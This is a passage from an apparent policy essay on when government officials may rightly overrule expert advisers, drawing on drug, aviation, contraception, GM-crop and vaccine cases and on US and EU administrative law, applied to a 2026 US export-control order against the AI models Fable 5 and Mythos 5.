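| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the results, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

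The failure of ENGAGE weakened the evidence from EMERGE, the favourable trial of aducanumab. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a single trial has a 2.5% chance of appearing to show a benefit. A company that runs two trials and counts only the better one has about a 4.9% chance of a lucky result. The failed trial is also evidence that the drug doesn't work. In *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, several advisers seem annoyed that the FDA, as well as Biogen, was nudging them towards the favourable trial.

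The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval rather than arguing that the committee had misread EMERGE. Under this procedure, which is for serious diseases, a company may rely on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA's stated reason was that the drug reduced amyloid. The committee had voted on whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, and nobody had voted no. But the FDA had not asked it to vote on whether less amyloid would mean slower decline, the assumption that now mattered most. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

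There was a reasonable case for approving Biogen's drug. Patients had a fatal disease that no drug on the market could slow, and many of them were willing to try one whose benefit was doubtful. They also risked side effects, since about a third of patients on the high dose had developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Biogen at first charged $56,000 a year for it.

Few patients took the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the further trial that the FDA had required, before the trial produced a result. The company said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and that its decision was unrelated to the drug's safety or effectiveness.

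The trial that could have proved the advisers right never finished, so aducanumab's withdrawal doesn't settle the question. Two other antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, have since modestly slowed patients' decline in trials that met their goals, which gives some support to the FDA's assumption about amyloid. But the advisers had judged the evidence for aducanumab itself, and nobody has produced better evidence for it since.

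### An airliner between two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

FlightGlobal reports that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 reminding pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, and that its analysts finished a risk analysis of the fleet on 3 December. They expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft. They estimated that if nobody corrected MCAS, there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life, which Good Morning America puts at about 45 years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa,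 bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346.

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision before Congress in December 2019. He said the agency had believed that the emergency directive was enough, Aerospace America reports. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds. Boeing was meanwhile working on new software.

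The figure of 15 crashes was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds, because it covered decades of flying with no fix, while the FAA had to decide about the few months before Boeing finished one. If each of 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, and 15 crashes amount to one every 9,600 aircraft-years. Only about 350 of the aircraft were in service that winter, and they flew for a total of about 93 aircraft-years in the 97 days between the analysis and the Ethiopian crash. By this rough calculation, the FAA's estimate implied about a 1% chance of another such crash in that time.

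An official with that figure might have thought it acceptable to wait for the software. But two crashes in under five months, in a fleet that small, are much easier to explain if the estimate was far too low than if an outcome with a 1% chance happened to occur. The assumption about pilots is a likely source of the error. American accident investigators found that the crews of both aircraft had faced many alarms at once, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

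The FAA's analysts were right that the defect was likely to cause more deaths, but wrong about how soon. A manager who fully accepted their analysis could still have left the aircraft in service, so the case is less simple than the usual story of managers who ignored their engineers. The better question for the FAA was how far to trust a forecast that depended on the reactions of pilots who had never heard of the system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", among other things. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report, but the forecast of 15 crashes came from the FAA.

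After the Ethiopian crash, regulators disagreed about whether to ground the MAX until there was reason to believe it was safe, or let it fly until there was reason to believe it wasn't. China grounded it the next day and the EU the day after that, before anyone knew the cause. That same day, the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It reversed itself a day later, citing new evidence that the two flights that crashed had behaved alike. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with new software and extra training for pilots.

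### Plan B, from 2004 to 2013

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that a woman takes within 72 hours of unprotected sex. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In April 2003 its maker applied to sell it over the counter, because the pills work best when taken soon after sex and finding a doctor takes time. Two advisory committees, meeting jointly that December, voted 23 to 4 in favour, but the FDA refused the application on 6 May 2004.

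Much of what outsiders know about the refusal comes from *Food and Drug Administration* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's auditors interviewed the officials and read their minutes and emails. The refusal letter came from Steven Galson, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre. He said he was concerned about girls under 16. He thought their judgement was still developing, that easy access to the pills might lead some of them into riskier sex, and that data on older teenagers could not settle the question. In the company's study of how women used the product, only 29 of 585 participants were aged 14 to 16, and none was younger.

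Data on younger teenagers were limited, and one FDA reviewer who favoured approval also thought the sample too small to assess risky behaviour. But the staff pointed out that in the same study, 82% of participants aged 16 or under took the second pill on time, compared with 78% of older participants. The staff also found five other studies in which researchers had given women the pills in advance. In one, with 2,090 participants aged 15 to 24, unprotected sex became less common and sexually transmitted infections did not increase. The agency had routinely applied findings about older people to teenagers, and Galson told the auditors that his reasoning was unprecedented for an over-the-counter application.

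The timing of the decision looks worse than the reasoning behind it. Four senior officials told GAO that their superiors had announced the refusal months before the staff finished their reviews in April. Galson denied this and said he had made up his mind only in the final weeks, though he also said he had been "90 percent sure" in January. On 2 May, four days before he signed the letter, he emailed a colleague asking for help with the wording about teenagers' cognitive development. The email suggests that he was not waiting for the scientific argument before deciding, although people do sometimes reach a sound conclusion before they put it into words. The FDA disputed GAO's account, arguing among other things that senior managers naturally get involved in controversial cases.

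The dispute over the emergency contraceptive Plan B lasted nine more years. In 2006 the FDA allowed sales without a prescription to women aged 18 and over. In 2009 a federal judge in New York, Edward Korman, found that the agency had given in to pressure from the Bush White House, and he ordered it to include 17-year-olds. In 2011, under Barack Obama, the FDA was ready to approve a one-pill version for all ages, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered it to refuse. She pointed out that the company had no data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant, and that about 10% of girls begin to menstruate by the age of 11.1.

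In *Tummino v. Hamburg*, Korman (2013) gave several reasons for thinking this an excuse. Eleven-year-olds would make up a tiny share of users, and they could already get the drug with a prescription. The FDA let shops sell other drugs that it had found unsafe for children, with only a warning on the label. The restrictions were also hindering people entitled to buy the pills. Researchers posing as 17-year-olds telephoned 943 pharmacies, and in 19% of the calls they were wrongly told that they were too young to get the drug at all. Korman ordered the FDA to lift the limits. In May, as RAPS reports, he called Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". In June the government agreed to comply and dropped its appeal. Korman's memorandum recording this also gives the advisers' 2003 vote as 27 to 1, but the auditors list that count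 for a different question, whether the study's findings applied to the general population, including teenagers.

The evidence on whether teenagers could use the pills properly favoured the advisers from the start, and nothing in the record later weakened it. Yet a Republican and a Democratic administration gave almost the same reason for refusing, which suggests that it had some appeal beyond one party. Many parents would object to a shop selling the pills to a 12-year-old even if she could follow the instructions perfectly. American drug law did not recognise this objection about values as a ground for refusal, so officials who held it had to present it as a doubt about the data. As Korman put it, the standard is the same for aspirin and for contraceptives, and it depends on whether the buyer can use the product safely and effectively.

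### European bans on GM crops

European governments were in a similar position with genetically modified (GM) crops, which carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to make maize poisonous to insect pests. When the EU approves a GM crop, companies may in principle sell it in every member state. At the time of the dispute, a national government could suspend an approved crop within its borders if it had new grounds to think the crop was dangerous. Six governments did so. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* lists nine bans across Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg.

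The EU's scientific committees had assessed these products before approval. Several of the governments defended their bans by citing possible harm to butterflies and other insects, and the use of genes for antibiotic resistance in some of the plants. In 2004 the European Food Safety Authority examined their evidence and found nothing in it to justify the bans.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. They challenged the national bans and a wider halt in EU approvals that had begun in 1998, as ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains. The EU replied that it was defending its right to admit GM products only after carefully assessing their risks, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

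WTO rules require governments to base food-safety and plant-health restrictions on a risk assessment, but allow provisional measures when there is too little scientific evidence for one. The EU relied on this exception, a limited version of the precautionary principle, but the WTO panel found that it did not apply. According to InforMEA's summary of the September 2006 ruling, nothing in the record indicated that there was too little evidence to assess the risks, and none of the nine bans rested on an assessment. The University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006) quotes the panel's resulting presumption that the governments were maintaining the bans without sufficient scientific evidence.

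The panel did not rule on whether GM crops are safe, so a government could have lost this case over a product that later proved harmful, simply because it had not done the paperwork. The ruling also had little practical effect. Several governments kept or renewed their bans on growing GM crops, and a majority of EU ministers repeatedly voted down the European Commission's attempts to make them lift the bans.

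In March 2015 the EU changed the law to let national governments ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farming policy, economic effects or keeping conventional harvests free of GM material. Governments may not contradict the European Food Safety Authority's assessment of the environmental risks when they do this. Within months, 19 of the 28 member states had used the new procedure to stop GM crops being grown in all or part of their territory.

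The law didn't reduce the number of bans, but it let governments be more open about why they imposed them. A minister whose voters disliked GM farming no longer had to justify a ban with evidence of environmental harm, such as a study of butterflies. In the National Research Council's 1983 terms, the EU left risk assessment to its scientists and gave governments more room in risk management. However, reasons such as "farming policy" are so broad that they could justify almost any ban, which leaves a farmer who wants to grow the crop with few grounds to challenge it.

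Later evidence supports the European experts' advice on the safety of GM food and, somewhat less clearly, their advice on farming. In 2016, the US National Academies reviewed about 900 publications and found no sign that food from GM crops is less safe to eat than other food. The same review described weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkiller as a major problem for farmers in places where GM crops were common.

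### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually adopts the committee's advice, which often determines whether insurers must pay for a vaccine. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, removed all 17 members. He said that the committee was riddled with conflicts of interest and that only replacing every member would restore public trust.

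Ministers are entitled to change their advisers, and an official who sincerely believes that an industry has captured a committee may not want to wait years for its members' terms to expire. But conflicts of interest are individual, so Kennedy could have removed only the members who had one and explained what it was. Instead, he dismissed everyone, and the replacements he chose had, in a federal judge's later view, too little relevant expertise.

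The new committee soon reversed some of the old one's advice. Since 1991 the committee had recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B, and reported cases among children and teenagers had fallen by about 99%. In December 2025 the new members voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the dose at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. They also weakened the advice on COVID-19 vaccines. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children.

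The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring federal advisory committees to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of the new members, set aside the committee's votes and suspended the CDC's January changes. The administration appealed only the block on the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee while a court might block anyone he chose. Some of the appeals judges also had doubts about Murphy's order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why blocking the appointees was a lawful or justified remedy.

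The United States has had no working vaccine committee. By the time of the hearing, the committee had not met since March, had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third. The administration says the committee can't issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines without a quorum. Without waiting for the committee, President Trump signed an executive order in August that called for doctors to spread childhood shots over separate visits, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). The same article reports that Kennedy was looking for members for another body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which had last met in 2024.

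It is too early to judge this case by its effects on health. A baby who catches hepatitis B at birth may not develop liver disease for decades, and the court suspended the new advice after about three months. Murphy's ruling was about how Kennedy chose the members, so it doesn't settle whether their advice was wrong. But nobody has produced new evidence against the old recommendations that would explain such a quick reversal.

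The case also shows that counting divergences between decisions and expert advice can easily mislead. In January 2026, the CDC's position on hepatitis B matched the vote of its official advisers, but this was because the secretary had replaced the previous advisers. Judging whether a government follows its experts therefore also requires knowing who picked them and what happened to their predecessors. The same applies to the US institute that tests AI models.

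### How the corrections came about

| Case | Officials compared with the experts | What changed the outcome | Time taken | Did events favour the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | Laxer | Medicare restricted payment, and Biogen withdrew the drug | Over 2.5 years | Mostly, but no trial settled it |
| 737 MAX | Laxer | A second crash | 3 months | Yes, and the danger was greater than they had estimated |
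| Plan B | Stricter | A federal court order | 9 years | Yes, on whether teenagers could use it properly |
| GM crops | Stricter | An EU law that allowed bans on other grounds | 8.5 years after the WTO ruling | Yes on food safety, less clearly on farming |
| Vaccine committee | Replaced the experts | A federal court order, under appeal in October 2026 | 9 months | Too early to tell |

Restating the evidence rarely changed an official's mind. FDA staff presented their extra studies on Plan B to the agency's commissioner in February 2004, and the European authority published its opinion on the GM bans, but neither action affected the decision. The pressure to change came from outside the responsible office, from an insurer, a court or a disaster.

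The courts and the WTO panel mostly avoided ruling on the science. Judge Korman objected that the FDA had departed from its own practice without explaining why. The WTO panel objected that the bans were not based on a risk assessment, and Judge Murphy objected that the committee was unbalanced. Judges can handle such questions without deciding how a hormone or a gene works, but they need a standard procedure to compare the decision with, and a legal duty on officials to follow that procedure or explain why they didn't.

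The strict decisions lasted longest. The harm they caused made no headlines, as when a woman couldn't get Plan B in time or a farmer couldn't plant a certain maize, whereas a plane crash forced the FAA to act within days. This fits the worry that people overlook the harm done by restrictions, but these are only a handful of cases, and the lenient approval of aducanumab also lasted for years, with hardly any public sign of harm to patients.

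### Where the likeness to AI fails

A company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter normally submits one study of how people use the product and another of whether they understand the label. Everyone in the Plan B dispute accepted that these were the right kinds of study, so they could argue about something as specific as 29 teenagers out of 585. AI developers had no such agreement about how to rate a safeguard bypass when the US government ordered Fable 5 offline.

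The drug and vaccine regulators also had standing committees that met in public and counted votes. The FDA's decision can be described as overruling a 23 to 4 vote because 27 named advisers had read the same file and answered the same question. The closest equivalent for Fable 5 was the security specialists' open letter, which nearly all of them had apparently signed without seeing the research behind the order.

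AI regulators also have less time than the FDA had. Women had used Plan B on prescription for four years before the committees voted, and the drug that Korman ruled on in 2013 contained the same hormone as the one the FDA had refused in 2004. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so regulators can't collect decades of data on it before deciding, and a correction that takes nine years would come far too late to matter to anyone who wanted to use the model or was harmed by it.

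These differences weaken the case for deferring to AI experts as readily as to a drug committee, but they don't justify trusting an official's instinct instead, because the official lacks the same data and usually has less training. Even in a mature field with established methods, experts can disagree, as the FDA's reviewers did over aducanumab.

The 737 MAX is probably the closest parallel. Aviation has some of the best safety records of any industry, but MCAS was new software with little history of use, and the FAA's analysts had to guess how people would react to it. Their forecast was an exact-looking number that was probably wrong by a wide margin. Evaluators of frontier models are in much the same position when they have to guess how attackers or customers will behave.

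### The problem with famous cases

These five cases do not show that experts are usually right when officials overrule them, because people remember disagreements that end in a scandal, a lawsuit or a crash. If Boeing had delivered its new software in February 2019, hardly anyone outside aviation would know that the FAA had estimated 15 crashes.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose officials overrule their experts 100 times, and the experts turn out to be right in 50 cases and wrong in 50. The decision causes a scandal in 20 of the cases where the experts were right, but attracts attention in only 2 of the cases where they were wrong, because disasters that don't happen get little coverage. Someone who studied only these 22 well-known cases would find that the experts were right in 20 of them, or 91%, although the true figure was 50%.

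GAO auditors reviewed every application from 1994 to 2004 to move a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale. Advisory committees had considered 23 of them, and GAO found that the FDA followed their advice in all but two, or about 91% of the time. One exception was Plan B. The other was the painkiller Aleve, which the FDA approved in 1994 after its advisers had voted against it. There was little disagreement in that case, because the company had made changes to meet the advisers' objections before the approval.

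That figure measures how often officials followed the advice, but not how often the advisers were right. To find that out, someone would have to track all 23 drugs for years afterwards, including the ones nobody disputed, and check whether people had used them safely.

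## When may officials rightly overrule experts?

If someone did follow all 23 drugs for years and found that the advisers had been right about every one, we would have good reason to believe the next committee. We would still have to settle who should decide whether a drug goes on sale, and how sure that person should be before deciding. Philosophers have argued about both questions for decades, and judges have had to answer them in practice.

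### How much proof is enough

Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid ethical decisions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence needs to be. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug was free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

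His point can be put as a formula. Let F be the loss from restricting a safe model, and M the loss from leaving a dangerous one on sale. If a restriction prevents the harm, it has the lower expected loss when the probability of danger is above

F / (F + M)

The formula also implies that an official who restricts a model at a 5% probability of danger is treating a missed danger as at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary restriction. Evaluators can help estimate the probability, but their evaluations can't determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

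Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted 10% as the right figure, which again means judging the evidence good enough.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found such judgements much earlier in the research process. In one of her examples, from a study of dioxin in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many animals had cancer. Someone who fears missing a carcinogen more than raising a false alarm will tend to count the borderline slides as cancer. An AI evaluator faces the same choice when an exploit only partly works but must be scored as either a success or a failure.

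Officials therefore have more freedom to reject experts' verdicts than to reject their results. "Minor", "acceptable" and "safe" all contain a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. When Anthropic called the flaws that Fable 5 had found minor, an official could accept the whole list of flaws and still disagree that they were minor. Douglas later argued that values may influence how much proof a person demands, but may never replace that proof. A minister's wish to keep a model on sale, for example, is not a reason to think it harmless.

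### Knowledge and authority

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows best is therefore entitled to be obeyed. His answer to such an expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The security professionals who signed the open letter about Fable 5 may well have been right that rival models were just as capable. The Commerce Secretary had a reason to listen to them, but being right would not have given them the power to put the model back on sale.

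Estlund's argument is about who may give orders and doesn't settle whom to believe. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, but the right to refuse is not evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. Unlike the patient, officials also make decisions for other people. Estlund thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedures that produce them tend to do better than chance. An official who ignores what the government's own testers know therefore has a weaker claim to be obeyed.

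Experts can make it easier or harder for officials to use this authority well. In *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2007) distinguishes advisers who argue for one policy from honest brokers, who lay out a range of policies and their probable effects. He is most critical of "stealth" advocates, who present their preferred policy as though the science required it. An honest broker advising on Fable 5 might have listed a weekend's suspension, a new filter, access for verified customers only, and no action, with the likely effect of each on attackers and defenders. An official could then have chosen an option the adviser disliked without overruling any finding.

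The ideal is hard to meet. Nobody can list every option, and an adviser can steer a minister just by leaving one out. Meeting it also takes time, and officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

### When an appeal to values hides a factual claim

Officials can abuse all of these arguments. A minister who has lost the argument about the evidence can say that he is less willing than the experts to gamble with national security. This sounds like a value judgement, which experts have no special standing to dispute. But his decision still depends on a factual claim about what other products can do. If attackers can get the same help from another product, his order prevents very little.

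One way to tell whether an official disagrees with experts about values or facts is to ask him to suppose that the experts are right about the facts. If he would still make the same decision, the disagreement is about values; otherwise, he is disputing the facts and should give some evidence. Officials can answer insincerely, so it helps to look at their other decisions too. An official who really can't tolerate any gap in a powerful model's safeguards will restrict every powerful model that has one. The administration's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 is some evidence of such consistency.

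The reverse can also happen. With Plan B, officials presented what was probably a moral objection as a doubt about the data. In both cases, the public ends up debating something other than the real reason for the decision.

### The parts of a decision about a model

An order such as the one on Fable 5 combines questions of several kinds.

| Question | Kind of question | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|---|
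| Could attackers extend the bypass to the model's most dangerous abilities? | Technical | Evaluators who have the model and the bypass |
| Do rival models give the same help? | Technical | Evaluators, including outside ones |
| Is a hostile group using the method, or trying to? | Intelligence | Security agencies, and the developer, which holds the logs |
| Which government networks are still open to attack? | Technical, but largely secret | The agencies that defend them |
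| Would cutting off foreign nationals stop the likely attackers? | Technical and intelligence | Security specialists with clearance |
| How small a chance of a serious attack justifies cutting off hundreds of millions of users? | Values | Officials who answer to voters |
| Should losses to foreign users count as much as losses to Americans? | Values | Officials who answer to voters |

Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department about most of this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations and the names of the organisations behind them. They asked whether publicly available models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, whether the department had evaluated all of them against one standard, and what threshold of evidence it had applied. They offered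 to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary.

Secret intelligence is an official's best reason to overrule outside experts. Moussouris could judge what Amazon's researchers had done with Fable 5, but she could not know from their paper whether a foreign spy agency was preparing to do the same. However, such intelligence is mostly about attackers, so it gives an official little reason to doubt a test of what the model can do.

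Intelligence can also be wrong, and technical experts with clearance may be able to tell. In 2002 the CIA believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Centrifuge specialists at the US Energy Department saw the secret evidence and thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets. American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion agreed with the specialists. Officials can therefore justify overruling outside experts by pointing to secret evidence those experts haven't seen, but this is a poor justification for overruling the government's own testers, because officials can show them the evidence.

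### What American courts expect of regulators

Most federal regulators in the United States work under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained how this standard applies when an agency reverses a policy. The Reagan administration had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to fit nearly all of their cars with easily detachable automatic belts, so the safety agency no longer believed that the rule would save many lives. The Court ruled against the agency, partly because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. Under the ruling, regulators must examine the relevant data and show how the facts led to their choice, and courts will set aside a decision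 if the agency's explanation "runs counter to the evidence before the agency".

William Rehnquist and three other justices agreed with the majority about airbags but not about seat belts. He wrote that a change of administration brought about by voters is a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits. This is close to Estlund's point, since winning an election can entitle a government to weigh lives against costs differently. Rehnquist still expected the government to stay within what the evidence and the law allowed.

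Eighteen days earlier, the Court had been much more lenient with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), it let the commission license reactors on the assumption that buried nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody could know this about waste that would stay dangerous for thousands of years. The justices held that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

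An official who has to guess what attackers will do with a new AI model could reasonably ask for the same deference. But the commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and relied on its own specialists. A minister who has overruled the specialists has a weaker claim to deference, because expertise is what would justify it and the experts disagreed with the minister.

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what such a statute means. They may still give some weight to an agency's reading, especially one it has held consistently for years. The ruling left in place the deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices. A judge would therefore decide independently whether a statute covers AI models, but would still defer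 to an agency's reasoned finding that a particular model was dangerous.

### The European rule

European judges have addressed more directly whether officials may overrule scientists. Denmark banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the EU withdrew its approval of the drug in 1998, and the manufacturer sued.

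In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed. It held that EU institutions may reject a scientific committee's opinion because the committee has neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. But they must give specific reasons, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. They can base those reasons on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of similar weight. In this case, they had used parts of the committee's own analysis and reports from other scientific bodies. The court added that a purely hypothetical risk can't justify a ban, although institutions don't have to wait until the harm is proven.

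On the same day, in *Alpharma v Council*, the court considered an antibiotic on which the institutions had not consulted the committee. It said they may act without the committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances, and only if something else guarantees scientific objectivity.

The rule makes officials separate their political reasons from their scientific ones. An institution that accepts the committee's estimate but wants a lower level of risk can say so and defend the choice politically, but it must produce scientific evidence if it disputes the estimate. The rule's weakness is that judges are poorly placed to tell whether two bodies of evidence are scientifically equal, and an institution that looks hard enough can usually find a report that supports its position.

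### The authority behind the June order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's export control bureau uses such letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comments that normally precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, and that the letters often precede a public rule.

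Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

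The statute fits the letter fairly well, because it expressly lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control. But the statute covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment, and the four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the required process. Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress that these letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get, S&P Global reports. That explains why no one else had to approve the letter, but not how the two models had come to count as an identified technology.

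The regulation fits less well. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that fear to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

Fable 5 users send requests and receive answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The export control bureau had long held that this kind of use is not an export. Mayer Brown counts three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if existing controls already covered it.

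For foreigners inside the United States, the export rule applies only to a "release" of controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model releases no such technology, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory with access can distil the model and so copy much of its ability. But its regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can work back from it to the source code. Access therefore doesn't normally count as a release just because someone could laboriously extract the technology.

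The government has respectable arguments. Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and sees a frontier model as the sort of dual-use capability they exist to control. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, so the legal question depends on the disputed evidence about the bypass.

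Lutnick had the strongest case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. These employees were also among the people best able to repair the safeguards.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a public rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that requires a licence to ship advanced chips abroad if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The licence is for the chips, although the bureau is worried about their remote use. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely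 reversing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the bureau also deleted the entry for AI model weights from its list of controlled items. The government had never enforced that entry, but its removal makes the June letter look even more like an exception.

### Could a court have reviewed the order?

Congress exempted most export control decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that *Loper Bright* and *State Farm* apply. Without that exemption, a judge would decide what "export" means under *Loper Bright*, and the bureau's own consistent opinions would count against it. Under *State Farm*, the department would have to show its evidence. The exemption, in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Administrative procedure* (2024), removes both the duty to invite public comment and the usual right to judicial review.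 The previous export control law, from 1979, had a similar exemption, which the National Academies described as unique among the major export control statutes of its time.

One reason for such exemptions is that a public hearing about a weapon component could teach an enemy what to buy. Another is that a shipment may leave if a judge delays an export control for a month. But the exemptions matter more now than they once did. Donohue (2026) observes in *The National Security Administrative State* that far more departments and agencies are concerned with national security now than when Congress wrote the 1946 act, which had its own exceptions for military and foreign affairs.

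Some routes to court remain. A company can get ordinary review of a civil penalty, but only by disobeying the order first, and Lutnick's letter also threatened criminal penalties. It can argue that the department acted wholly outside its powers, but the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. Constitutional claims are more promising, because courts don't treat them as barred unless Congress clearly says so.

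Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the 2018 act and that the model's answers were informational material that Congress protects from some trade restrictions. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block.

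In Anthropic's other dispute, the California judge had the government's file when she struck down one of the Pentagon's supply-chain labels. She called the record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also wrote that an empty appeal to national security is not a "blank check", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the file on Fable 5 is slim, because no court has made the department produce it.

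### Conditions for a justified departure

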